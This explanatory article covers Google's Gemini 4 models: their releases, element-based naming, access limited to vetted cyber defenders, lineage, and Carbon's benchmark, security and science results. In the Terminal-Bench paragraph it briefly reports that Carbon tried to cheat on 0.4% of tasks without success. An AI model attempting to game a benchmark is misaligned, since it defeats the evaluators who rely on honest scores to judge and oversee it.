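# Google's Gemini 4 models: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

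## What did Google release, and what came before it?

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. They take in text, images, audio and video, and most of them answer in text or computer code. Google uses them in its Gemini app and in Search, and sells access to software developers and businesses. The Gemini 4 set has four models. Argon went on sale on 13 October 2026, and Google released Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

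Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the date each model became generally available, meaning that ordinary customers could use it without applying. Google announced Argon and Carbon 13 days before their respective dates and gave only cybersecurity specialists access in the meantime.

| Model | Announced | Released | Intended use | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
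| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Long, difficult work in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science | Vetted cybersecurity defenders |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | The same fields, with more weight on sustained software engineering | Vetted cybersecurity defenders |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | Fast, cheap everyday coding and agent work | Developers, including those who pay nothing |
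| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | Complex coding and analysis at a lower cost | Paying developers and businesses |

Argon and Carbon are the top Gemini 4 models. Rojas (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, describes Hydrogen as the workhorse tier beneath them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who signs the company's launch posts, calls Hydrogen a "daily driver" for agents in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). Neon sits between Hydrogen and the top two models. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents it as a model for complex work at a lower price, and the Free Press Journal describes it as mid-tier in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

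On 1 December, seven weeks after putting Argon on sale, Google announced that it would retire the model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's notices, Google will send all developer requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December. The two models cost the same per unit of text, but Carbon can use more text on a hard task, so Google advises developers to review their settings before the switch. On 2 December Google also released Gemini 4 Live, for spoken conversation, and Gemini 4 Live Translate, for interpreting between languages.

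### Basic terms

A token is the unit in which a model processes input and generates output, and Google bills by the token. It can be a single character, a whole short word or a piece of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words. Audio and video are also converted to tokens, at 32 per second of audio and 263 per second of video.

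The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. For all four Gemini 4 models, the limit is 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly 630,000 to 840,000 English words. An hour of video would nearly fill it, using about 947,000 tokens at Google's published rate.

Developers use the models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. For example, a travel company's app might send a customer's email to the Gemini API and get back a draft reply. The company would pay for the tokens in both.

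A Gemini model writes out some reasoning before it answers, and the thinking level controls how much. Argon and Carbon have three levels (low, medium and high), and Hydrogen and Neon add a fourth, xhigh. Developers see only a summary of the reasoning but pay for all of it, at the same rate as the answer. A 200-token reply that took 4,000 tokens of reasoning therefore costs as much as a 4,200-token reply with none.

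An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. To fix a bug, it might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model those tools and runs the steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On agent benchmarks, the harness can matter as much as the model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reports results on the coding benchmark SWE-sweep with two harness setups. With each model in its own developer's harness, Neon scored 39.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 8.3%. With both in a shared harness, Mini-SWE, Neon scored 12.8% and Sol scored 11.6%, reducing Neon's lead from about 31 points to about one.

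Most of the history of the generation before Gemini 4 comes from Google's model cards and API changelog. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model and what the model's limitations are.

### The Gemini 3 generation

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, exactly a year before Neon. It sold that generation in three tiers. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* presents Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Flash followed on 17 December, and Google advertised it in the API changelog as a rival to larger models at a fraction of their cost. Flash-Lite, the tier for cheap, high-volume work, arrived in March 2026 with version 3.1.

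Google then updated the tiers at very different rates. It updated Pro once, to 3.1, on 19 February 2026, and the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no later Pro model. It released Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 between May and early September, the last three in about six weeks. These Flash updates were incremental. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), for example, describes a "workhorse model" built on 3.5 Flash that codes better and uses tokens more efficiently.

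Gemini 3.8 Flash, dated 2 September, was the last Gemini model before Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) recommends it for running general-purpose agents at scale without great expense. The model accepts up to about a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, and writes up to 64,000 tokens of text. Its knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains and only to January 2025 in others. Google made it available in the Gemini app, the API, its cloud platform for businesses, AI Mode (the conversational part of Google Search) and Antigravity, its platform for building software with agents.

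Selling several sizes lets customers choose how much capability to pay for. A larger model generally does more arithmetic for every token, so it costs more to run and tends to answer more slowly. An engineer looking for a fault in a large program may accept that, but a shop that sorts 100,000 customer messages a day probably won't if a small model sorts them nearly as well. If Google sold only one model, it would be either too expensive for the shop or not capable enough for the engineer. Thinking levels offer a similar trade-off within one model, and Google DeepMind describes them for 3.8 Flash as a control over the mix of quality, cost and delay.

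The tiers also rank models only against others of their time. On 1 December 2026, Google began sending API requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most powerful model in June 2025, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap-tier model. Gemini 4 did not immediately displace 3.8 Flash. CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing security flaws in code, supported all four Gemini 4 models by 23 November, but Google Cloud kept 3.8 Flash as the default.

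By September, Google still lacked a new model at the top of its range. It announced Argon more than seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) said Argon came after "months of delays and a leadership shakeup" at DeepMind and described Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Argon's launch

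In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the model on 30 September as one for real-world coding, knowledge work in companies and cyber defense, and said it was "rolling out soon". Google had also replaced the Pro and Flash labels with the names of chemical elements. According to Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google initially gave access only to approved cybersecurity partners, through its Fairwind Program for vetted defenders. Google had designed Argon to find flaws in software, judge how serious they are and write fixes. The first two abilities would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, which is a good reason to give defenders access first.

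On 13 October, Google extended Argon access to developers, enterprises, scientists and paying consumers, according to a second post with the main title *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that in Search the model went to subscribers of Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. Those subscribers also got it in the Gemini app, where Google promised them more direct answers with less repetition and fewer clichés, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026). These are Google's descriptions of its own product, and they give little indication of how large the improvement was.

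The Fairwind Program continued after the public release. On the same day, Google released a separate version for defensive security work, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive. Only customers Google has approved through Fairwind can use it. Google has since released similar versions of Carbon and Neon on the same terms.

Argon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files, and produces text. It can also run code, call a developer's functions, and operate a computer through its screen. These abilities are close to those of Gemini 3, whose models already took the same media and about a million tokens of input. The larger change is in output length. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.8 Flash could produce at most 64,000 tokens. Argon's input and output share one limit of 1,048,576 tokens, so a developer who sends 900,000 tokens of documents leaves 148,576 for the response.

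The model produces this output in stretches of at most 65,536 tokens. To continue after a stretch ends, the developer's program sends back a marker, called a "continuation token", and the model resumes where it stopped. Google calls this a long decode. At launch it was available through one of Google's two main programming interfaces for Gemini, and the other gained it on 5 November. Google Cloud specifies in its entries for Hydrogen and Neon that output includes reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, and an agent that works for hours can use a great many tokens on reasoning and tool calls.

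### What Google has not disclosed

Google has published much less about how it built these models than about what they can do. Franzen noted on 28 October that the company had given no parameter count, which is the number of values adjusted in training and the usual measure of a model's size. Google had also released no technical report by then and had not said whether Argon has a new architecture. It disclosed a little more a year earlier in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. It gave few numbers there too, but it identified the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are used for any given token, and said it had not made the model by modifying an earlier one.

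Google updated Argon's model card on the day of the public release. Google DeepMind's index of model cards has none for Carbon, although the index's latest entry dates from 5 November, eight days after Google announced Carbon. Google normally uses a new model's card to name the model it builds on, as it did when it traced 3.8 Flash to 3.7 Flash. Prices and speeds are only weak evidence of the models' relative sizes, because Google chooses both the price and the hardware.

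## Why are the models named after elements, and how are they related?

Google does not appear to have explained publicly why it named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Its API changelog gives each model's purpose but doesn't explain the names. According to 9to5Google, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, proposed the name "Gemini" because the twins it refers to suited two research teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, that had started working together on the project. The name was also a nod to NASA's Project Gemini, which tested technology ahead of the Moon landing. Google considered star names too. The element names may continue this scientific theme, but that is a guess.

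### What the old names told buyers

The number in a Gemini 3 name showed how recent the model was, so 3.8 Flash came after 3.7 Flash. The word after the number indicated the tier, and with it the model's rough size, speed and price. Google described 3.1 Flash-Lite as "optimized for speed, scale, and cost efficiency", and in October it promised "Flash-level" speed and cost for an image generator. Developers could also write the tier into their programs. A request to `gemini-flash-latest` went to the Flash model Google had most recently assigned to that name.

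The tiers were a less reliable guide to how capable a model was. In May 2026 Google called 3.5 Flash its most intelligent model for sustained agent and coding work, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was nominally in a higher tier.

An element name has neither of these parts. The elements' atomic numbers (the number of protons in an atom) don't match the models' order of release or the prices in Releasebot's copy of the changelog. They don't match the models' strength either, at least on the two leaderboards that 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. One is the text leaderboard of Arena, a platform where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The other, Agent Arena, ranks models on agent tasks.

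| Model | Atomic number | Order of release | Standard price per million output tokens | Text Arena rank | Agent Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1 | 3rd | $7.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Carbon | 6 | 2nd | $20 | 1st | 4th |
| Neon | 10 | 4th | $15 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Argon | 18 | 1st | $20 | 2nd | 11th |

The figures don't rise or fall steadily from top to bottom in any of these columns, so atomic number doesn't track any of these things.

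The two leaderboards also rank the models differently, so Google could not have put them in a single order of strength. The text scores are very close, at 1528 for Carbon, 1520 for Argon and 1512 for Neon. On Arena's Elo-type scale, Carbon's 16-point lead over Neon means people would prefer its answer about 52 times in 100. The differences on agent work are much larger, with Argon well behind.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a score of 61 for Neon at its highest thinking level and 60 for Carbon. At its default level, Neon scores 59.6, just below Carbon, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. In October, Argon trailed Carbon by 126 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, a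 test of knowledge work by agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

By 19 November Google had built the theme into AI Studio, its website for trying out models, where developers now choose a model from a periodic table. The Chinese commentator 知识引力场 (2026), in *谷歌AI Studio实装元素周期表模型选择器*, complained that the picker doesn't show which element is the big model and which the small one, and found Anthropic's literary names more intuitive. That seems fair, since a haiku is shorter than an opus and Anthropic's Haiku is a smaller model than its Opus.

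The old tiers have survived behind the new names. Leaked code sorts the Gemini 4 models into Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, with Argon, Carbon and Neon all under Pro, according to 自由時報's *Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. The evidence for Hydrogen is better because it comes from Google, whose Hydrogen migration guidance is written for developers moving from 3.8 Flash. That makes Hydrogen look like the next Flash. Google also still uses the Flash name publicly, as in Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a video model it released on 5 November, three weeks after Argon went on sale.

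### How Google divides the work

Google distinguishes Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen mainly by how long a job lasts and how often it comes up. TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon* places Neon between Carbon, which is for the hardest long projects, and Hydrogen, which is for fast everyday work. Kavukcuoglu says Neon is for "complex, high-frequency workflows", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

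Suppose a bank wants an agent to check several hundred loan agreements every day. Each agreement is difficult, but the work is constant, so the time and cost per agreement matter a lot. According to Google, Neon is the model for this kind of work. The bank would use Carbon to rebuild its payment software and Hydrogen to correct a form on its website.

Google recommends Carbon and Neon for nearly the same kinds of work. Its changelog lists software engineering, knowledge work and science for both, and adds cybersecurity defense only for Carbon. Their difference in speed, however, fits Google's division of the models. Artificial Analysis found that Neon took about 21 minutes per task at its highest thinking level, compared with about 36 for Carbon.

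The index scores fit Google's claim less well, because Carbon, the model for the hardest work, scored one point lower than the model for recurring work. Carbon could still be better on projects that run much longer than the tasks in these benchmarks. An average score would not show that, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim.

### Argon's short life

Argon started with the most prominent role in the family but has none in this division. Kavukcuoglu launched it on 13 October under the subtitle "Built to solve your hardest problems", and Google called it "our most capable model" in that day's changelog. Four weeks later Google called Carbon "our most capable reasoning model". Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin reported on 19 November. On 25 November the journalist 杨 still described Argon as the family's all-rounder, based on a reading of the leaderboards. Google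 announced the model's retirement six days later.

On 15 December, Google will start sending Argon requests to Carbon and remove Argon from the AI Studio picker. In its notice, copied by Releasebot, Google recommends Neon for developers who want faster replies and lower token use. The notice does not mention Argon Cyber Permissive, the version for vetted security defenders.

Argon's introductory discount ended on 30 November, one day before the notice, so developers will have had only two weeks to buy the model at full price. Google has also begun to leave Argon out of new features. On 3 December, it let developers change a model's standing instructions mid-conversation, but listed support only for Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

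Google has treated superseded updates within a tier in much the same way. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August. Within eight weeks, by 8 October, it was redirecting requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. Argon will have lasted nine weeks. Argon and Carbon also share a price, usage limits and a request format. This suggests that Carbon is the next version of Argon, and that the two never had separate places in the range. Under the old scheme Google might have called them 4 Pro and 4.1 Pro, so customers would have seen that one was due to replace the other.

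### The family tree

Carbon is reportedly based on Argon, and Hydrogen and Neon are reportedly adapted from Carbon. These descriptions are said to come from Google's model cards, but Google DeepMind's index of cards can't confirm them because the only Gemini 4 card it lists is Argon's. That card reportedly describes Argon as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", the same wording Google used for Gemini 3 Pro. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples.) If these reports are correct, Argon is the original model in the family and the other three descend from it.

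Even if the wording is right, it reveals little about how Google made the models, because "based on" is a stock phrase in the company's model cards. Google DeepMind used it for 3.8 Flash, an incremental update of 3.7 Flash that takes the same kinds of input and still writes text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) also uses it for an image generator built on the text model Gemini 3 Pro. Turning a text model into an image generator must have taken quite different work from updating 3.7 Flash.

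At least three methods could fit. The simplest is further training, in which engineers adjust the finished model's parameters using new examples. The model stays the same size, so each token costs about as much to produce as before. Carbon's price is the same as Argon's, which is consistent with this.

In distillation, engineers run a large model on many inputs and record its answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. They then train a second model to reproduce these outputs. The second model has its own parameters and can be much smaller, which would suit Hydrogen.

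Pruning is another way to make a model smaller. Engineers remove the parts of the network that contribute least, then retrain what remains to recover some of the lost ability.

Neon could be the product of any of the three. Artificial Analysis measured about 110 output tokens per second for Neon and about 57 for Carbon. Neon would be faster if it did less arithmetic per token, but Google could get a similar difference by running a model of the same size on faster chips or by having each chip serve fewer customers at once.

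The method matters to anyone who has already tested one of the models. Further training tends to preserve most of a model's knowledge and many of its faults. A distilled model learns only what its parent's outputs convey, and can develop new faults. A company that has spent weeks finding Carbon's faults would therefore want to know how many of them Neon shares. Neon's training cutoff date would be a small clue, since a shared date might indicate shared data, but Google has not given one, according to TrustList.

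More model cards might not help much. Google DeepMind refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for the architecture of 3.8 Flash. If Google does the same for the newer Gemini 4 models, the references will lead back to Argon, and the company has disclosed little about Argon's design.

### Is the family complete?

Neon filled the gap between Hydrogen and Carbon, but Google still has not released a Gemini 4 successor to Flash-Lite for the bottom of the range. When it retired Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1 December, it redirected requests to 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model from July.

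The leaked code contains a possible replacement. 自由時報 reported that it lists an unreleased model called Gluon under Flash-Lite, and two more, Krypton and Cobalt, under Pro. A gluon is the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, not an element, so Google may not be committed to naming the whole range after elements.

The code also contains the name Ultra, in a category marked "other". This may refer to Google's existing AI Ultra subscription, though some people took it for a flagship model meant to compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable models.

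The evidence for Helium, the most discussed candidate for a fifth element, is weaker. The name appears in the leaked material, and some testers connected it with a model on Arena that responded quickly and did well at programming and interactive 3D scenes. They guessed that it was a new lightweight model. But Arena labeled it "gemini-4-carbon-high", the expected label for Carbon at its high thinking level, and had ranked Carbon at that level since late October. The reported speed could mean that it was a different model, but a faster setup for Carbon would also explain it.

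On 2 December, Google added two speech models to the family, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate, whose names describe what they do instead of referring to elements. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that Google is adding them to the Gemini app, Search, Translate and Meet. Developers previously had to choose between one model for quick conversation and another for slower reasoning. With Live, they can get both from a single model by changing its thinking level.

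As of 6 December Google had not announced specifications, prices or release dates for Helium or any of the other leaked names.

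## What can Gemini 4 Carbon do, and who can use it?

Google markets Carbon as the Gemini 4 model for long, difficult tasks, mostly in software engineering and security. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model and singled out its "cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities".

### Who can use it

When Google announced Carbon on 28 October, it limited access to "a subset of cyber defenders", with more to follow through the Fairwind Program. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that Google said it did this because it was taking part in voluntary pre-release testing by the US government and wanted to adjust its safeguards before a wider release. Everyone else was to get Carbon "as soon as possible".

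On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Developers reach it through the paid Gemini API, and businesses can select it in Gemini for Business. Consumers need a Google AI Ultra subscription, which costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the US, depending on usage limits (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Argon had also been open to subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan. Scientists may be able to avoid the fee by applying to Google DeepMind for six free months of the highest usage tier in Antigravity.

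Ultra subscribers can use Carbon in the Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity. In AI Mode, they pick "4 Carbon" from a menu in the search bar. Google's help page, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*, requires users to be at least 18, be signed in with a personal Google account, and live in a supported country. Daily limits also apply and vary with demand and the subscription plan. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, Google gave no timetable at the release for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans.

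Heavy users can reach the limits quickly. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, the developer paddo (2026) describes running four coding sessions in parallel on the $99.99 plan the morning after the release. After just over two hours, Antigravity stopped all four because they had used up the quota, and the next allowance was about two hours away. Thirteen test runs had finished, and four stopped partway through a fix. The sessions used the medium thinking level, and the high level would normally use more tokens.

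Google reset everyone's Antigravity limits on 1 December but did not say how large the new allowance was, according to EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026). Google removed Argon from the Antigravity menu at the same time. Three weeks earlier, it had still recommended Argon over Carbon for most coding, Keverenge reported.

### What long-horizon work involves

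A long-horizon task has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an online shop charges about one customer in 10,000 twice. An agent looking for the cause might work like this:

1. It writes a script that places test orders until a double charge appears.
2. It reads the code for the checkout, the payments and the queue of waiting orders, and guesses that some customers click "Pay" twice.
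3. It blocks second clicks and runs the script again. The double charge still appears, so it undoes the change and notes that the guess was wrong.
4. It adds logging to every stage and leaves the script running for several hours.
5. In the logs, it finds that the queue sends a payment again whenever the bank is slow to reply.
6. It gives each payment a unique number so that the bank can ignore repeats.
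7. It runs all the shop's tests, discovers that refunds no longer work, and repairs them before reporting back.

A leading model could probably do any one of these steps, but completing all of them is harder because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish about 90% of the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes they notice, as this one does in steps 3 and 7, so it is very important that they check their work.

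Google mostly attributes Carbon's strength to this kind of care. According to the launch post, as paddo quotes it, Carbon works by "using more tokens than Argon to explore thoroughly, reason deeply". Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, reports that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's internal tests. That would help on a long job, where one false claim can misdirect all the later steps. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, however, Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon.

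Very long jobs can also exceed the context window. At the 57 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, Carbon could write almost 5 million tokens in a day, more than four times what the window holds. An agent spends part of its time waiting for tools, so the actual total would be lower. But over several days the harness would still have to save notes or summaries and feed them back to the model, and the quality of those notes would affect the result.

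### Has Carbon really worked for days?

Google said its teams "have seen Carbon run for days", in a statement quoted in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). The company said the model kept working after failed attempts as it diagnosed bugs and wrote fixes in large codebases. Some of this work was on low-level systems, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026).

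This is weak evidence. The press accounts of the statement don't specify a project, a success rate or how much humans helped. An agent can also run for days without accomplishing anything, so the length of a run doesn't measure skill. KIberblick also pointed out that in October nobody outside the Fairwind Program could check the claim.

The examples Google published in November are more specific. *今天起，Gemini 4 Carbon 正式上线，但不是所有人都用得上* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, describes several. In the longest, Google gave Carbon seven public planning documents containing 206 engineering drawings and had it reconstruct the company's Platform 37 office building. Carbon produced an interactive 3D model of about 906,000 triangles, using several agents in ten separate overnight runs rather than one continuous run. The triangle count doesn't show how accurate the reconstruction is.

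Two examples come from customers. The team behind the coding tool OpenCode couldn't get its desktop app to work with existing interface frameworks. One of its engineers, Kit Langton, gave Carbon a list of requirements before leaving work. By the next day, Carbon had written a new interface library in the programming language Rust and rebuilt the app. The software company HubX asked Carbon to fix 16 real bugs in a codebase with about 14,000 tests, and reported that it fixed 94% of them (presumably 15) without breaking anything else. Google chose which customers to feature, so these results may be better than average.

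Outside developers have tried Carbon on shorter jobs. In paddo's test on a real codebase, 17 of Carbon's 20 runs were clean, the best result so far, and each fix took about 30 minutes. Argon had 16 clean runs, and a difference of one is too small to show which model is better. Kernel's *Why is Gemini 4 Carbon taking so long?* (2026) reports that Carbon took close to an hour on private bug-fixing tasks that usually took Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra a few minutes. Kernel also quotes a developer who timed Carbon at 22 minutes on its low thinking level and Opus 5.5 at under 10 minutes on high.

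Carbon can work for a long time, which is often a drawback when fixing an ordinary bug. Working longer might help on multi-day projects, but there is little public evidence about those yet.

### Google's benchmark table

Google DeepMind compares Carbon with Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 17 benchmarks. Bold marks the highest score in each row, and a dash means Google gives no score.

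| Field | Benchmark | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Intelligence Index v5.0 | **59** | 50 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| General | Vals Index v2.2 | **70.4%** | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.2% | — |
| Coding | SWE-sweep | **9.6%** | — | 9.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Coding | FrontierSWE 2 | 61.2% | 55.0% | **65.5%** | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | **65.2%** | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
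| Computer use | OSWorld-2.1 | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | **87.2%** | 76.8% |
| Computer use | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | **77.4%** | 69.0% | 73.1% | 71.6% | — |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench | **53.9%** | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
| Knowledge work | Vending-Bench 2 | **$16,484** | $13,718 | $15,515 | $9,235 | $5,422 |
| Images | Chartography | **72.5%** | 71.6% | 71.0% | 66.3% | 46.2% |
| Images | Blueprint-Bench 2 | **58.6%** | 54.4% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 41.9% |
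| Long context | GraphWalks | **96.2%** | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics | RiemannBench | 72.0% | **76.0%** | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | **64.8%** | 52.9% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 43.3% |
| Security | CWE-bench | **71.0%** | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Security | ExploitGym | **54.8%** | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | — |
| Security | SEC-bench Pro | **88.2%** | 83.4% | 85.4% | — | — |

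Franzen counted 15 rows in which Carbon has the highest result, but it leads in only 14. It trails on FrontierSWE 2, OSWorld-2.1 and RiemannBench. The count reaches 15 if one leaves out Argon and counts Carbon's tie with Astra on RiemannBench as a lead. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 0.1 points on SWE-sweep and 0.2 on the Vals Index.

Outsiders ran at least some of these tests. In its labels, Google credits Artificial Analysis with its own Intelligence Index and both Terminal-Bench rows, and the software company Zapier with AutomationBench. Pogorelec describes the three security scores as external evaluations. Google does not state on its page who ran the tests in the other ten rows.

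The comparison also became outdated quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before Carbon's general release, and Fable 5.2 soon replaced Carbon in first place on the Intelligence Index.

#### Coding

SWE-sweep is a software engineering benchmark on which every model in the table scores below 10%. Google doesn't describe the tasks on its page. Carbon's 9.6% probably comes from the shared Mini-SWE harness, because Opus 5.5's 3.6% matches the score Google lists for it with that harness in the later table for Neon.

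In FrontierSWE, agents work on large, open-ended engineering projects that can take many hours. It is the closest of the three coding tests to the sustained work Google recommends Carbon for. Carbon scored 61.2%, about six points higher than Argon but behind Astra (65.5%) and Opus 5.5 (62.3%).

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to do on a command line, such as compiling a program or repairing a server. Carbon has a clearer lead here, scoring 65.2% against 59.6% for Opus 5.5. Google found that Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the tasks and never succeeded, according to Deutscher, so cheating is unlikely to explain the lead.

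#### Office work and running a business

OSWorld tests how well a model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Google reports results only for the offline part of the test, on which Carbon scored 81.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%. A company that wants an agent to click through old software with no API might therefore do better with Opus.

In Agents' Last Exam, an agent uses a computer to complete long professional tasks from many occupations. Carbon scored 77.4% and Astra 73.1%. Google lists the test under computer use for Carbon, but under knowledge work in its tables for Hydrogen and Neon.

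AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete assignments that involve several business applications. For example, an agent might have to find a new customer's details in an email, add them to a sales database and schedule a call. Carbon scored 53.9%, more than 11 points above the best rival score, although Argon had already reached 51.3%. Carbon still fails nearly half the assignments, so a business would need someone to check its work.

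In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance. Like FrontierSWE, the benchmark tests long-horizon work, because one bad decision can hurt the business for months. Unlike on FrontierSWE, Carbon came out ahead, finishing with $16,484 to Astra's $15,515 and Argon's $13,718.

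#### Long documents and mathematics

GraphWalks tests whether a model can use a very long input. The input lists links between points in a network, and the model has to find every point at a given distance from a starting point. It loses marks for points it misses and for wrong ones it adds. On inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Carbon scored 96.2%, Argon 84.2% and Astra 71.8%. Carbon's 24.4-point lead over Astra is its largest over another company's model. Carbon's score suggests that it can keep track of details across a whole codebase, though real code is much less tidy than a list of links.

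RiemannBench is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Carbon scored 72.0% and Argon 76.0%, which is odd if Carbon is simply an improved Argon. The difference could easily be chance if each model made 125 attempts, because Argon would then have got only five more right than Carbon. All the scores in this row are multiples of 0.8 points, which is consistent with 125 attempts.

### Security work

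Carbon leads on all three security benchmarks. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, ExploitGym tests whether it can work out if an attacker could exploit them, and CWE-bench, from the company Collinear, tests whether it can fix them. (CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of types of software flaw.) Carbon's lead is by far the largest on ExploitGym, where it scored 54.8% and Astra scored 42.4%.

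Pogorelec notes that these scores are for Carbon without its guardrails. Ordinary customers get the model with guardrails, which may block some of the same work, so the scores are probably a better guide for vetted defenders who use the less restricted version.

Google also reports results from its own teams. Its Chrome developers found Carbon "more than 10X better" at writing high-quality fixes than a large model from another laboratory, according to Deutscher. The comparison means little without knowing how many good fixes each model wrote. In Project Fortify, Google's internal security system, Carbon found 100% of the flaws in a scanning test. It classified flaws correctly 95% of the time, according to ifanr.

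The security company Wiz used Carbon to find previously unknown flaws at two large online software providers in under two hours. Google estimates that this would normally have taken weeks. Wiz belongs to Google, so its account isn't independent. SentinelOne, a separate security company, reported that Carbon found four real flaws that the other models in the company's tests had missed.

### Scientific work

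The most impressive scientific example involves the encrypted messaging service Signal. Google's researchers built AlphaProof Code, a system in which Carbon and other models restate security goals as mathematical theorems and write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The team proved key security properties of code for Signal's encryption protocol within weeks, using millions of lines of Lean. ifanr reports that similar work used to take specialist teams years. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a demonstration because checking it doesn't require trusting Carbon. But it covers only the properties the team chose to state, and Carbon had help from other models in producing it.

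In biology, Carbon examined laboratory records and raw data for reasons an experiment might not give the same result twice. It found samples that a machine had not mixed properly and traces of earlier samples left in an instrument.

Google also used a team of Carbon agents to search databases for distant relatives of proteins whose structures are hard to predict. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 use related proteins to help predict a protein's structure. For seven protein families with few known relatives, the agents increased the number of related sequences 40-fold on average. The added sequences could improve predictions without retraining AlphaFold, but they do not guarantee more accurate structures.

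## How good is Gemini 4 Hydrogen as a low-cost coding agent?

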